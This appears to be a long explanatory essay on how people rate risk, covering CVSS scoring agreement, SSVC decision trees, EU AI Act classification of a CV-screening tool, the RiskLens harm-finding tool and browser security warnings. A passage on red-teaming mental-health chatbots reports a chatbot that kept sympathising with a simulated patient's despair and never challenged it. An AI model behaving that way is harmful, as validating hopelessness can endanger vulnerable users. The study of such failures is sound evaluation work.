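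Zhang and colleagues then asked NVD and several other organisations to explain the disagreements. One explanation was that different ratings can both be correct. If a company ships software with an extra protection switched on, for example, a flaw may be harder to exploit there than in the original version. CVSS has optional metrics for adjusting a score to a particular environment, but they require more judgement. *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* found, in an experiment with 29 master's students, that this adjustment was significantly harder for a network divided into segments than for a flat one. Companies build the same language model into very different products, so an AI safety tool that doesn't specify the product will collect disagreements that aren't mistakes.

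### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two engineers judge the same 100 AI systems. They agree that 5 are high-risk and that 85 are not. They disagree about the other 10, and each calls a different 5 of those high-risk. They agree on 90% of all the systems, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them called high-risk.

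Each engineer has called 10 systems high-risk and 90 not. If they had handed out these labels at random, they would both have said "high-risk" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both "not" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The lower figure reflects what a safety team would care about here. Of the 15 systems that at least one engineer called high-risk, only 5 were called high-risk by both. If half the systems had been high-risk and the engineers had still disagreed on 10, with each calling 5 of those high-risk, kappa would have been 0.80. Kappas from different sets of cases are therefore hard to compare.

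Measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examined a system that lets AI agents make payments. Eight experts rated 25 threats to it, using the metrics of CVSS version 4 and ten extra factors for AI agents. The researchers worked out a severity band from each expert's answers, and the bands of any two experts matched 92% of the time. For the same ratings, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98, and Gwet's AC2 was 0.98. Both statistics correct for chance agreement and give partial credit for neighbouring bands, but AC2 is less sensitive to one band being much more common than the others. A tool's developers could pick whichever number looks best, so they should report the raw counts as well.

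High agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because raters can share a misunderstanding. Wunder and colleagues asked their 196 participants what the Availability metric covers. According to the documentation, it covers the performance and operation of the affected component, not access to data. Only 38% chose that answer, while 57% chose one that wrongly included data.

Official scores are an imperfect check. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) reports that NVD gave one flaw 8.8 while another database gave it 5.5. The CVSS formula has better support. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) found that its scores match the opinion of the experts who maintain CVSS to within 0.13 points on average. This makes the formula a good summary of expert opinion, but not necessarily a good predictor of harm. Anyone testing an AI safety tool has to decide whether its reference ratings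 should represent expert opinion or likely harm.

### Clearer metrics and decision trees

Version 4 of CVSS changes several of the metrics that caused trouble. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification drops Scope and has raters judge the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. User Interaction can now be None, Passive or Active. Visiting an infected page during normal browsing is Passive, while deliberately taking a specific action, such as importing a file, is Active. This addresses the case that split Wunder's participants 58 to 42.

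It is less clear whether raters now agree more. According to Zhang and colleagues, the group in charge of CVSS spent several meetings clarifying the User Interaction metric after version 4 came out, and revised the user guide. The experts in *Beyond the Mandate* agreed well with each other when using version 4 metrics, but they didn't rate the same threats with version 3 for comparison. They also had practice examples and a fixed description of each system, which may have helped them agree.

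A more radical remedy is to replace the score with decision trees. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the US cybersecurity agency CISA created a system of these trees in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, each answer leads to the next branch, and the last branch ends in a recommended action, such as repairing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) presented the trees as a hypothesis for others to test.

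The designers tested an early version themselves. In CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, six analysts, five of whom had written the system, each judged nine flaws, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation using it. Everyone worked from the same information sheets. The designers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of kappa to more than two raters:

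| What the analysts decided | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Exploitation (whether attackers already use the flaw) | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Exposure of the affected system | 0.48 |
| Value of the product in the supplier's portfolio | 0.26 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.15 |
| Impact on safety | 0.12 |
| Recommended action for the supplier | 0.23 |
| Recommended action for the user | 0.30 |

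These numbers are low for people who mostly wrote the questions, especially as they had already discussed their differences and could change their answers. The figures for safety and mission probably overstate the disagreement, because those questions had five possible answers and Fleiss' kappa treats neighbouring answers as complete disagreement. No two analysts were ever more than two steps apart. Even so, they agreed far more about whether an attack was already happening than about what harm it would do. This is a reason for an AI safety tool to ask about observable facts wherever possible, such as whether users have already got round a safeguard.

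CERT/CC made about ten changes after the pilot. The designers replaced the question about portfolio value and added advice on gathering information about safety and mission. They did not repeat the test with the new wording, so we know from the pilot which questions were bad, but not whether the new ones are better.

Some SSVC answers can come straight from data. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) counts a flaw as actively exploited if, for example, it appears in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It counts an attack as automatable if the CVSS record lists the attack vector as Network, the complexity as Low and the user interaction as None. Two people who apply these rules to the same record will always get the same result, but if whoever filled in the record misjudged user interaction, both will repeat the mistake.

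### Examples, groups and language models

Worked examples take little effort to produce, and FIRST already publishes 29 of them. The evidence that they help is indirect. Raters in Wunder's survey who used the documentation while scoring were more accurate, but careful people may be more accurate and also more likely to look things up. FIRST's training courses had no detectable effect, though only about a dozen participants had taken each one. Wunder and colleagues suggest bringing the scattered guidance together and improving the help inside the online calculator. This seems sensible, because 77% of raters used the calculator and only about a quarter used the official documents. The best examples would be borderline cases like the infected web page, where people most need the definition.

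Wunder's participants said that about ten people usually take part in an assessment, so a survey of individuals may overstate the inconsistency of companies' final scores. Scoring in groups reduces random errors but not shared ones. If five people voted independently and each had a 58% chance of answering correctly, as with the infected web page, the majority would be right about 65% of the time. On the Availability question, which 38% got right, the majority would be right only about 28% of the time.

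Discussion can work better than voting if somebody brings a good argument or looks up the definition, but it can also let a confident colleague win. An AI safety team could copy the procedure CERT/CC used. Each analyst answered alone and wrote down the evidence, the group then discussed the differences, and the records kept both the original and revised answers. With both sets of answers, a team can see afterwards which questions needed discussion.

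Language models can now do some or all of the scoring. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had five general-purpose models score more than 31,000 vulnerabilities. Performance varied with the model and the metric, and ChatGPT-5 had the highest precision. The researchers recommend richer descriptions, which would presumably help human raters too. In *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and Gourley (2026) had models predict scores from the vulnerable code itself. A small open model came close to the best cloud model, and companies can run it on their own computers if they don't want to reveal their flaws to an outside provider. *EvalSVA* (2025) simulates a group of experts. In one case, two of them disagreed about Attack Complexity, and the one with the wrong answer corrected it after seeing the other's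 reasoning.

A model with fixed settings could remove much of the variation that Wunder found in the same person's ratings over nine months. It is harder to establish whether the model's ratings are correct, because researchers usually judge such models against NVD's scores. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 40% when they trained a prediction model on one organisation's ratings and tested it on another's. They suspect that such models may be learning an organisation's appetite for risk instead of the severity of the flaws. A company that trains a model on its own past AI risk forms could have the same problem, and the model could also learn its engineers' misunderstandings of the questions.

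## How engineers rate the safety of AI systems

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts an AI system on the European market must assign the system one of the Act's risk levels, which determines what the law requires. Like a CVSS score, the level depends on someone's answers to a short series of questions, and a single answer can change it.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, for example by scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems are legal if the company meets a list of requirements, including assessing and managing the risks. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, have transparency requirements so that people know they are dealing with AI. All other systems count as minimal risk and have no requirements.

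### Classifying a CV-screening tool

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) presents the classification rules as an online decision tree, and two legal experts checked its logic. Suppose the engineer whose company sells software for sorting job applications answers the tree's questions. Her software reads CVs, scores the applicants, writes a short summary of each and gives recruiters a shortlist.

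| Question | Answer for the CV-screening software |
|---|---|
| Is the system sold or used in the EU, or does it affect people there? | Yes |
| Does an exemption apply, for example for military or scientific use? | No |
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, it infers scores and doesn't only follow fixed rules |
| Is it intended for a prohibited practice? | No |
| Is it a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment under listed EU product laws? | No |
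| Does it belong to one of the listed high-risk uses? | Yes, recruitment |
| Does one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) apply? | No |
| Does it profile people? | Yes |
| Does it interact directly with people? | Unclear, since recruiters use it but applicants don't |
| Could it generate text, audio, images or video? | Yes, the summaries |
| Does it recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data? | No |

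The software is high-risk. It also has transparency duties, because a system can belong to both levels at once.

Some of the answers in the table are less straightforward than they look. To count as an AI system under the Act, software must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence follows a fixed rule, so it would probably fall outside the Act, even if it treated applicants worse than the scoring software does. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces, so the software might become illegal if the company added a feature that judged applicants' moods in video interviews.

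The high-risk question itself is easy here, because the European Commission names CV-sorting software as an example. The exceptions are harder. A system on the list of high-risk uses can escape the high-risk level if it meets one of four conditions, which the law firms William Fry, in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, and Addleshaw Goddard set out:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
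- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The last exception probably doesn't cover the engineer's software, though she may well think it does because the software only prepares a shortlist and a recruiter makes the decision. The European Commission considered nearly the same case, a firm that uses AI to screen applications for apprenticeships, and concluded that none of the exceptions applied. Human oversight isn't enough to exempt a system, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and the exceptions don't apply to a system that profiles people. Scoring applicants probably counts as profiling, which in EU data protection law means roughly the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

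A simpler program that only copied each CV into a standard table would have a good case for qualifying, because Freshfields, another law firm, gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Software that schedules interviews would probably qualify too, since McCann FitzGerald expects in its *Employment Spotlight* that purely logistical tools will escape the high-risk level if they don't shape the outcome.

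The answers also depend on documents that the engineer may never have read. A system's risk level depends on its intended purpose, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define this purpose by the product's instructions, advertising, terms of service and technical documentation. If these materials present a product as suitable for almost any use and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product counts as high-risk. A clause that forbids use in recruitment doesn't prevent this classification if the advertising shows recruiters using the product. The marketing department can therefore change the correct classification without the engineer knowing.

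Customers can create a high-risk system too. If an employer takes a general chatbot that isn't classified as high-risk and sets it up to rank job applicants, the employer may take on the legal duties of a provider. An engineer at the employer should then answer the assessment questions, but she may think of herself as only a user.

### Dates and guidance as of December 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. For recruitment and the other listed uses, an amendment to the Act postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

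Other parts of the Act are already in force. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025, and a ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission published its guidelines on these duties on 20 July, as Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, so companies had little time to study them.

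The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. So for a borderline system, there may be no settled answer to check an engineer's classification against.

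### 78 practitioners classify their own systems

Schnitzer and colleagues, who all work at Siemens, tested their decision tree with employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff in many industries. In the first round, 11 people each classified a real AI system while at least two researchers watched through screen sharing. The systems included software that detects fights in camera footage from trains, a chatbot that answers questions about cybersecurity, and a program that controls heating and ventilation. All 11 were at least slightly familiar with the AI Act, which probably gave them an advantage over most engineers.

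Participants still struggled with the EU AI Act's terms. Some weren't sure whether their product was an "AI system". "Safety component" caused particular trouble, and the term matters because being a safety component can make a system high-risk. Other EU laws define it differently, so someone who knows the term from the rules on machinery could apply the wrong definition without noticing. Participants were also unsure what counted as direct interaction with people or as synthetic content.

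The question about product laws was even more demanding. It refers to 20 pieces of EU legislation, and the user has to know which products each law covers and when it requires an outside body to assess those products. Schnitzer and colleagues think this is far more than most practitioners can reasonably be expected to know.

People answered more confidently when their system had a clear purpose. Those whose systems had many functions or were still in development often found them hard to classify. This is a problem for products built on general-purpose language models, which tend to have many functions and keep gaining new ones.

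Several participants misclassified their systems because, when answering the tree's questions about prohibited practices, they considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of its intended use. Considering misuse is a good habit in safety work, so conscientious engineers may be especially likely to make this mistake. The Commission's draft guidelines distinguish intended use from foreseeable misuse, but if a company advertises a product for general use, its intended purpose can include high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

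The researchers revised the tool after the first round. They added examples, explanations of legal terms and summaries of the product laws. They also had users describe the system's inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight before answering. These descriptions don't affect the result, but they make the user decide what the system is before deciding how risky it is, which seems an easy improvement for any AI risk form.

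In the second round, 67 employees used the tool on their own after a short tutorial, while the software recorded their clicks. They opened definitions and examples most often, and links to the text of the law were the least useful kind of help. Only 6 opened an expert's contact details, yet in the survey afterwards, participants rated the availability of an expert as the most helpful feature. According to the researchers, this is because people who need an expert value one highly, while the rest don't care.

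That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for everyone. Twenty-one participants said they had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the one about product laws. Only six people looked up the expert, so at least 15 of those who had difficulty did not. They may have found the answer using the definitions and examples, or they may have guessed. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that uncertain practitioners may proceed with an answer that could be wrong.

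The study doesn't show how often this happened, because it measured confidence and the use of help but not accuracy. The researchers noticed several misclassifications but did not count them or report a reference rating for each system. The study also can't show how well the participants agreed, since each person classified a different system. In a follow-up survey of the first group, half of the respondents felt confident using the tool without assistance, but this doesn't show that they could use it accurately. One of the untrained students who rated CVSS flaws was confident and got every metric wrong. The paper's data don't establish its conclusion that the help features support "more consistent classification outcomes".

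*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif et al., 2024) tested whether people without legal training could classify AI systems correctly with a similar decision tree. Schnitzer and colleagues regard the result as early evidence that self-service classification is feasible. But Hanif's team used a draft of the Act, and the text changed before it became law and again with the 2026 amendment. The study that used the final law did not test accuracy.

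### Self-service or specialists

The best argument for letting engineers classify their own systems is that they know what the systems do. A lawyer who has never seen the CV software can't tell whether recruiters can change the ranking, or whether the summaries leave out part of an applicant's career. Specialists are also expensive, and small companies often have none. Companies are also expected by law to classify their own systems. The European Commission describes this as a self-assessment by the provider, supervised by national authorities, and refers companies in doubt to those authorities and its own service desk.

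The argument for specialists is that engineers may not notice their own mistakes. An engineer who wrongly applies the machinery definition of "safety component" has no reason to ask for help. A company that classifies a harmless system as high-risk wastes money and will probably look for the mistake. Classifying a high-risk system as minimal-risk saves money, and perhaps nobody will check the classification again until the system has harmed someone. Companies may even underrate a system's risk on purpose, which Gasiola, Cen and Zufall call "risk hacking" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

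Neither side has good numbers, so any recommendation is partly guesswork. Most of the difficulties in Schnitzer's study came from a few questions, which suggests dividing the work by question rather than giving it all to one group. The engineer could describe the system and answer the factual questions, such as whether it scores people or generates text. A specialist could decide whether a product law applies and whether the system qualifies for an exception. Most systems would probably not need the specialist, because they don't involve regulated products or the listed high-risk uses.

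Referral to a specialist should be automatic. Schnitzer's tool had a button for consulting an expert, and nine in ten people didn't click it. A tool could instead refer a case whenever the engineer claims an exception or answers "not sure", an option missing from the yes-or-no questions in Schnitzer's tree. Participants in the first round liked being able to justify their answers in a text box, and the specialist could check those justifications.

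Better guidance could reduce the number of referrals. Schnitzer and colleagues recommended an official catalogue of classified examples, and the Commission's draft guidelines now include many, in a version that companies can search online. Engineers today might do better than the study's participants, because the researchers finished collecting data before the Commission published either these draft guidelines or its February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The guidelines on the definition still leave some doubt, however, because they exclude certain systems with a "limited capacity" to analyse patterns without explaining how limited that capacity has to be.

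### Finding harms with RiskLens

Classifying a system under the Act mostly means comparing it with lists. If a system is classified as high-risk, the company must also assess its actual risks. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission has never presented a method for calculating it.

Probability alone can mean different things, depending on the event. Suppose the CV software unfairly rejects one applicant in 1,000 because of an employment gap caused by illness. For any one applicant, the probability is 0.1%. For an employer with 10,000 applicants, and assuming that the errors are independent, the probability of at least one unfair rejection is

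1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

A risk form should specify whether likelihood is per person, per customer or per year. Otherwise, two engineers could correctly rate the same risk as "very unlikely" and "almost certain".

Someone has to think of a harm before anyone can estimate its probability, and language models can help with this. Tang and colleagues describe an early tool, AHA!, that generates examples of how a system's failures might affect different groups of people. Farsight shows news stories, which it picks by comparing their wording with the user's prompt. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them into the AI Act's risk levels.

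RiskLens compares more than wording. Its ranking formula combines matches on the eight features with the similarity of the texts:

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they don't. The similarity of the two descriptions is s, each β is a weight, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Technology type has the largest weight, 1.178. If an incident scores 0.50 without a match on technology, a match would raise the score to 0.76. The way users interact with the system, for example by voice or text, has the smallest weight of the eight features, and a match on it would raise the same score to only 0.62.

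To set these weights in RiskLens, Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on six criteria, such as whether the incident was relevant to the product's context. They then adjusted the weights until the formula's scores came close to GPT-4o's ratings, which makes the formula a fast way to estimate how GPT-4o would rate an incident's relevance.

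The researchers also used GPT-4o to evaluate RiskLens. For 50 new products, they compared RiskLens's top five incidents with those of a simpler program that looked only at text similarity. GPT-4o chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). The researchers hid which program had selected each incident, but RiskLens still had an advantage because its formula was trained to imitate GPT-4o. One author therefore judged 50 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, and a second author checked the judgements. This makes the result more credible, though people from outside the project would have been better judges.

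The 86.2% figure is the share of comparisons that RiskLens won, not the share of incidents that were relevant, and some wins were easy. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler program found a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user. A program can have a high win rate against a weak alternative even if many of its suggestions are of little use.

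Participants in the user study named considerations that the eight features missed, such as vulnerable groups, national law and existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 features and retrained the model, and its win rate against the same simple program rose from 86.2% to 91.4% (224 of 245 comparisons). But they had also rewritten the criteria GPT-4o used to judge the comparisons to reflect what the participants said. The rise may be partly due to the new criteria covering the same considerations as the new features.

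The 21 participants agreed more strongly that they had considered a broader range of risks with the tool (an average rating of 4.24) than that they had become better at setting priorities (3.52). One participant said that reading the incidents "made my decision feel more defensible". A rating that feels defensible can still be wrong, particularly if the database contains few cases of the harm in question. The database only covers incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Job applicants rarely learn why software rejected them, so an engineer who finds no similar incident for her CV software shouldn't conclude that unfair rejections are unlikely.

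### Reading the results of safety tests

A company can also measure how a system behaves, but someone then has to interpret the numbers. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) built an interactive dashboard to help with this. It displays the results of red teaming, in which testers try to bring out a system's dangerous behaviour. The testers were language models playing 15 patients with alcohol problems. Each patient attended up to four weekly sessions, and between sessions the simulation determined whether they relapsed, gave up therapy or attempted suicide.

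Steenstra and colleagues ran 369 sessions with six "therapists", which included versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, a popular Character AI persona, a deliberately harmful chatbot and an official self-help booklet. Nine people, including AI engineers, red teamers, mental health professionals and policy experts, then evaluated the dashboard. The researchers conclude that it effectively helps such people audit chatbots. Nine users are enough to find the confusing parts of a dashboard, but too few to establish how often engineers would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

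An engineer who ranked the therapy chatbots by their total number of crises could conclude that the harmful one was fairly safe. All of its patients quit after the first session, so it had only a quarter of the planned sessions in which to cause a crisis. The researchers avoided this problem by using only first sessions when they compared the other chatbots with the harmful one. The software that counts crises also makes mistakes, and it correctly classified about 93% of a small set of sample statements.

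Some failures are hard to recognise without clinical knowledge. In a separate check of how realistic the simulated patients were, clinicians noticed that in some conversations the chatbot kept sympathising with a patient's despair and never challenged it. One patient's simulated thoughts were that this felt validating but confirmed the hopelessness. An engineer who read any single reply would probably see kindness. The team's mental health professional, rather than an engineer, should read whole conversations, even when the charts are clear.

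Even a single percentage can mislead people if they don't know what it is a percentage of. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for a test of factual knowledge. The rate leaves out every question the model got right and measures how often, on the remaining questions, the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Readers who don't know this could take a rate of 59% to mean that more than half of the model's answers were false.

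Suppose that two models each receive 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 280 |
| Questions declined | 164 | 420 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 23.6% | 28.0% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 28.2% | 48.3% |

Model B has the lower hallucination rate, but it gives more wrong answers, and almost half of the answers it gives are wrong. An engineer who chose it for a customer help line because of its 40% rate would misinform more customers. The rate is still useful because it describes what a model does when it lacks the knowledge to answer, and in those cases Model B is more likely to decline. This difference could matter more for a product whose questions are much harder than those in the test. A test report can prevent most of the confusion by giving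 the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers next to the rate.

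## How people understand and obey a security warning

After an assessment tool calculates a rating, someone has to read it and decide what to do. The best evidence about this step comes from web browsers, because browser makers can show different warnings to different users and count how many people leave the page. Much of the research concerns warnings about problems with a website's certificate.

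A certificate is a digital document that confirms a website's identity. When a user opens a secure (HTTPS) page, the browser checks the certificate and encrypts the data sent in both directions. If the check fails, the browser stops loading the page and displays a warning, because an attacker between the user and the website could be reading or changing the data. Syrian internet users saw such warnings when their telecoms ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook. But a badly configured website or the log-in page of a Wi-Fi network can trigger the same warning, and the browser usually can't identify the cause.

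Felt and colleagues set out what a user needs to know to make an informed decision. The threat comes from the network, so a user at an airport should ask whether its Wi-Fi is trustworthy, not whether the website looks honest. The data at risk is the user's data on that website, including anything already there, but not the files on the user's computer. Users should also be able to judge the chance of a false alarm. Banks rarely misconfigure their websites, so a warning on a bank's site is more likely to be real. In an earlier interview study, six non-experts believed the opposite, that they could ignore warnings on banking sites because banks have good security.

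### A simpler text that people still misunderstood

In 2014 the Chrome team rewrote the browser's certificate warning. The old text mentioned "a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted" by the computer's operating system. The new one had the heading "Your connection is not private" and a single sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The reading level fell from US 11th grade to between 6th and 7th grade.

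To test comprehension, Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 survey responses from people who answered one question in return for free access to a website. Each person saw the text of one warning, either the new one or the existing one from Chrome, Firefox, Internet Explorer or Safari. All five texts had the same neutral layout.

| What could happen if you ignored this error? | Correct answer | Correct with the new text | Correct with the other four |
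|---|---|---|---|
| While checking email (2 choices) | A hacker might read your email | 49.2% | 35.9% to 39.3% |
| On facebook.com (5 choices) | A hacker might see photos friends have posted | 12% | 10% to 14% |
| On bankofamerica.com (5 choices) | A hacker might see bank statements | 18% | 14% to 20% |

The new text did best on the email question, but the question had only two choices, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The wrong choice was that the computer might get malware. Felt and colleagues suspect that the older texts misled people. Respondents may also have already believed that computer warnings are about viruses, but the survey couldn't settle this because every group saw a warning text. Some of the improvement could come from matching words, since only the new text mentioned "messages" and the correct answer was about email.

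On the questions about data, most people overestimated the danger. With the new text, 75% of those asked about Facebook and 65% of those asked about the bank chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer. This mistake can do harm even though it encourages caution, because a user who thinks every warning means all their data is at risk has no reason to be more careful on a bank's website than on a recipe site.

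The third measure was about false alarms. People rated how likely it was that a hacker could see their bank balance while they paid bills, or their choice of films while they watched movies. They rated the bank risk higher whichever text they saw. Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that people have some ability to judge false alarms, but I'm wary of that reading.

 People may simply think that hackers care more about bank balances than about films.

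Felt and colleagues had followed the published advice on warnings, but parts of that advice conflict, because a text that is short, simple and free of jargon can't easily be specific and complete as well. Even simple words can mislead. *Designing Better Security Warnings*, by Firefox's developer Mozilla, reports that the word "connection", which is also in Chrome's new heading, made people think their internet connection was bad.

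### Four versions of the Chrome warning

The new warning also followed what Felt and colleagues call opinionated design, which uses layout, colour and button placement to steer people towards the safe choice. The old warning gave the safe and unsafe choices equal prominence. In the new one, the safe choice was a bright blue button, and the link for continuing to the website appeared only after the user clicked a plain grey link labelled "Advanced".

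For a month in 2014, the researchers randomly gave some users of Chrome's pre-release versions one of four warnings and measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people did not continue to the website:

| Text | Design | Adherence | Warnings displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

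The first two rows differ only in text, which changed adherence by 1.2 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. The second and third rows differ only in design, which added 26.2 points. The yellow background, which the researchers had expected to help, lowered adherence by 5 points. They didn't test the old text in the new design, so it's unclear whether the layout would have worked as well with the jargon.

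Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014. Among users who shared their statistics, adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. The first measurement after the release covered 20.2 million warnings in less than four weeks, so people heeded about 5 million more warnings than they would have at the old rate. The effect probably wasn't due to novelty, since it lasted and most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month.

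A warning can still fail in ways that its adherence rate doesn't show. Chrome's statistics didn't show which warnings were due to real attacks, so nobody knows whether people left during one. A user who couldn't find the link to continue, or who opened the same page in another browser, also counted as adherent. The researchers monitored Chrome's help centre and saw no complaints about a missing link, but people who switch browsers may not bother to complain.

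Comprehension may still affect behaviour. The new text improved understanding of only one of the three points, and only to the level expected from guessing, so an experiment in which people understood the warning might have a different result.

### What makes a warning hard to ignore

The 2014 redesign changed the button, the link and the layout together, so it doesn't show which change caused the effect. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested some features separately in an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014). SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS. They measured click-through rates, the share of warnings that users bypass. The rate was 67.9% for Chrome's usual warning, 68.9% with an added picture of a policeman, and 66.5% with a picture of a criminal. A copy of Firefox's warning, displayed in Chrome, lowered the rate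 to 56.1%, and it was equally effective without its picture of a human figure.

The copied warning required two clicks to continue, but 98% of the people who made the first click also made the second. Extra clicks don't seem to deter people who have already decided to go on. The "Advanced" link in the later redesign may have worked differently, because users had to realise that it led to the website. If so, some of the gain came from making the unsafe choice hard to find.

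A warning also has to interrupt people. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) invited 60 people to a supposed study of online shopping. After the participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, the researchers sent them fake Amazon and eBay emails that linked to phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal log-in details. Some participants saw an active warning, which blocked the page until they made a choice. Others saw a passive warning, a small box that they could only dismiss.

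| Warning | Participants | Entered details on a phishing site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

Egelman and colleagues report that 79% of participants heeded the active warnings, although their counts imply 30 of 39, or 77%. The passive warning did no better than no warning, but it was an especially weak passive warning because it could take five seconds to appear and anyone typing at that moment dismissed it by accident. Participants used the browser they already had, so differences between Firefox and Internet Explorer users may explain part of the difference in results between the two active warnings.

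Many participants stayed safe without understanding the attack. About a third of those who heeded a warning by leaving the phishing site still believed that their orders would be cancelled, as the fake emails had threatened. But understanding did seem to help, since people who could explain phishing were more likely to heed the warnings.

A redesigned warning can get more people to comply and still leave many unprotected. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory study of certificate warnings with 100 people. On a bank's website, 90% ignored the small dialog box in Firefox 2 and 55% ignored the full-page warning in Firefox 3. Some participants found the newer warning so complicated that they asked to switch browsers. The researchers' two designs did better than the existing warnings, but too many people still ignored them. Cranor, one of the researchers,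 told SC Magazine that warnings "are not an effective way of addressing computer security".

### 25 million warnings in everyday use

Field data soon made that verdict look too pessimistic, partly because people take more risks in a laboratory than at home. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), counted how users of Chrome and Firefox responded to 25.4 million real warnings. The click-through rates differed enormously:

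| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, but most clicked through the sixth, Chrome's certificate warning. Felt and colleagues copied Firefox's design in a 2014 experiment and estimated that design accounted for between a third and half of the gap in click-through rates between the two browsers. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to continue, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If a user left one website after a warning but visited another nine times despite the warnings, Chrome would record nine click-throughs in ten warnings, and Firefox one in two. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important websites, such as PayPal, where they might have been especially careful.

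Users paid some attention to the reason for a warning when they could see it. They clicked through 81.8% of Chrome's warnings about certificates from an untrusted issuer, but only 57.4% of those about expired certificates. Chrome explained the problem in the main text of the warning. Firefox explained it in a later dialog box, and the type of error made little difference to how often its users clicked through. Very few people looked for more information. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button for 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the sample clicked Firefox's "Technical Details". These results are another reason for an AI safety tool to display the answers behind a rating, as LightSC does.

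Akhawe and Felt also found some evidence that technically skilled people ignore warnings more often, which would matter for tools aimed at engineers. They treated the use of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, as one sign of skill:

| Click-through rate | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware | 7.1% | 18.2% |
| Firefox, phishing | 8.9% | 34.8% |
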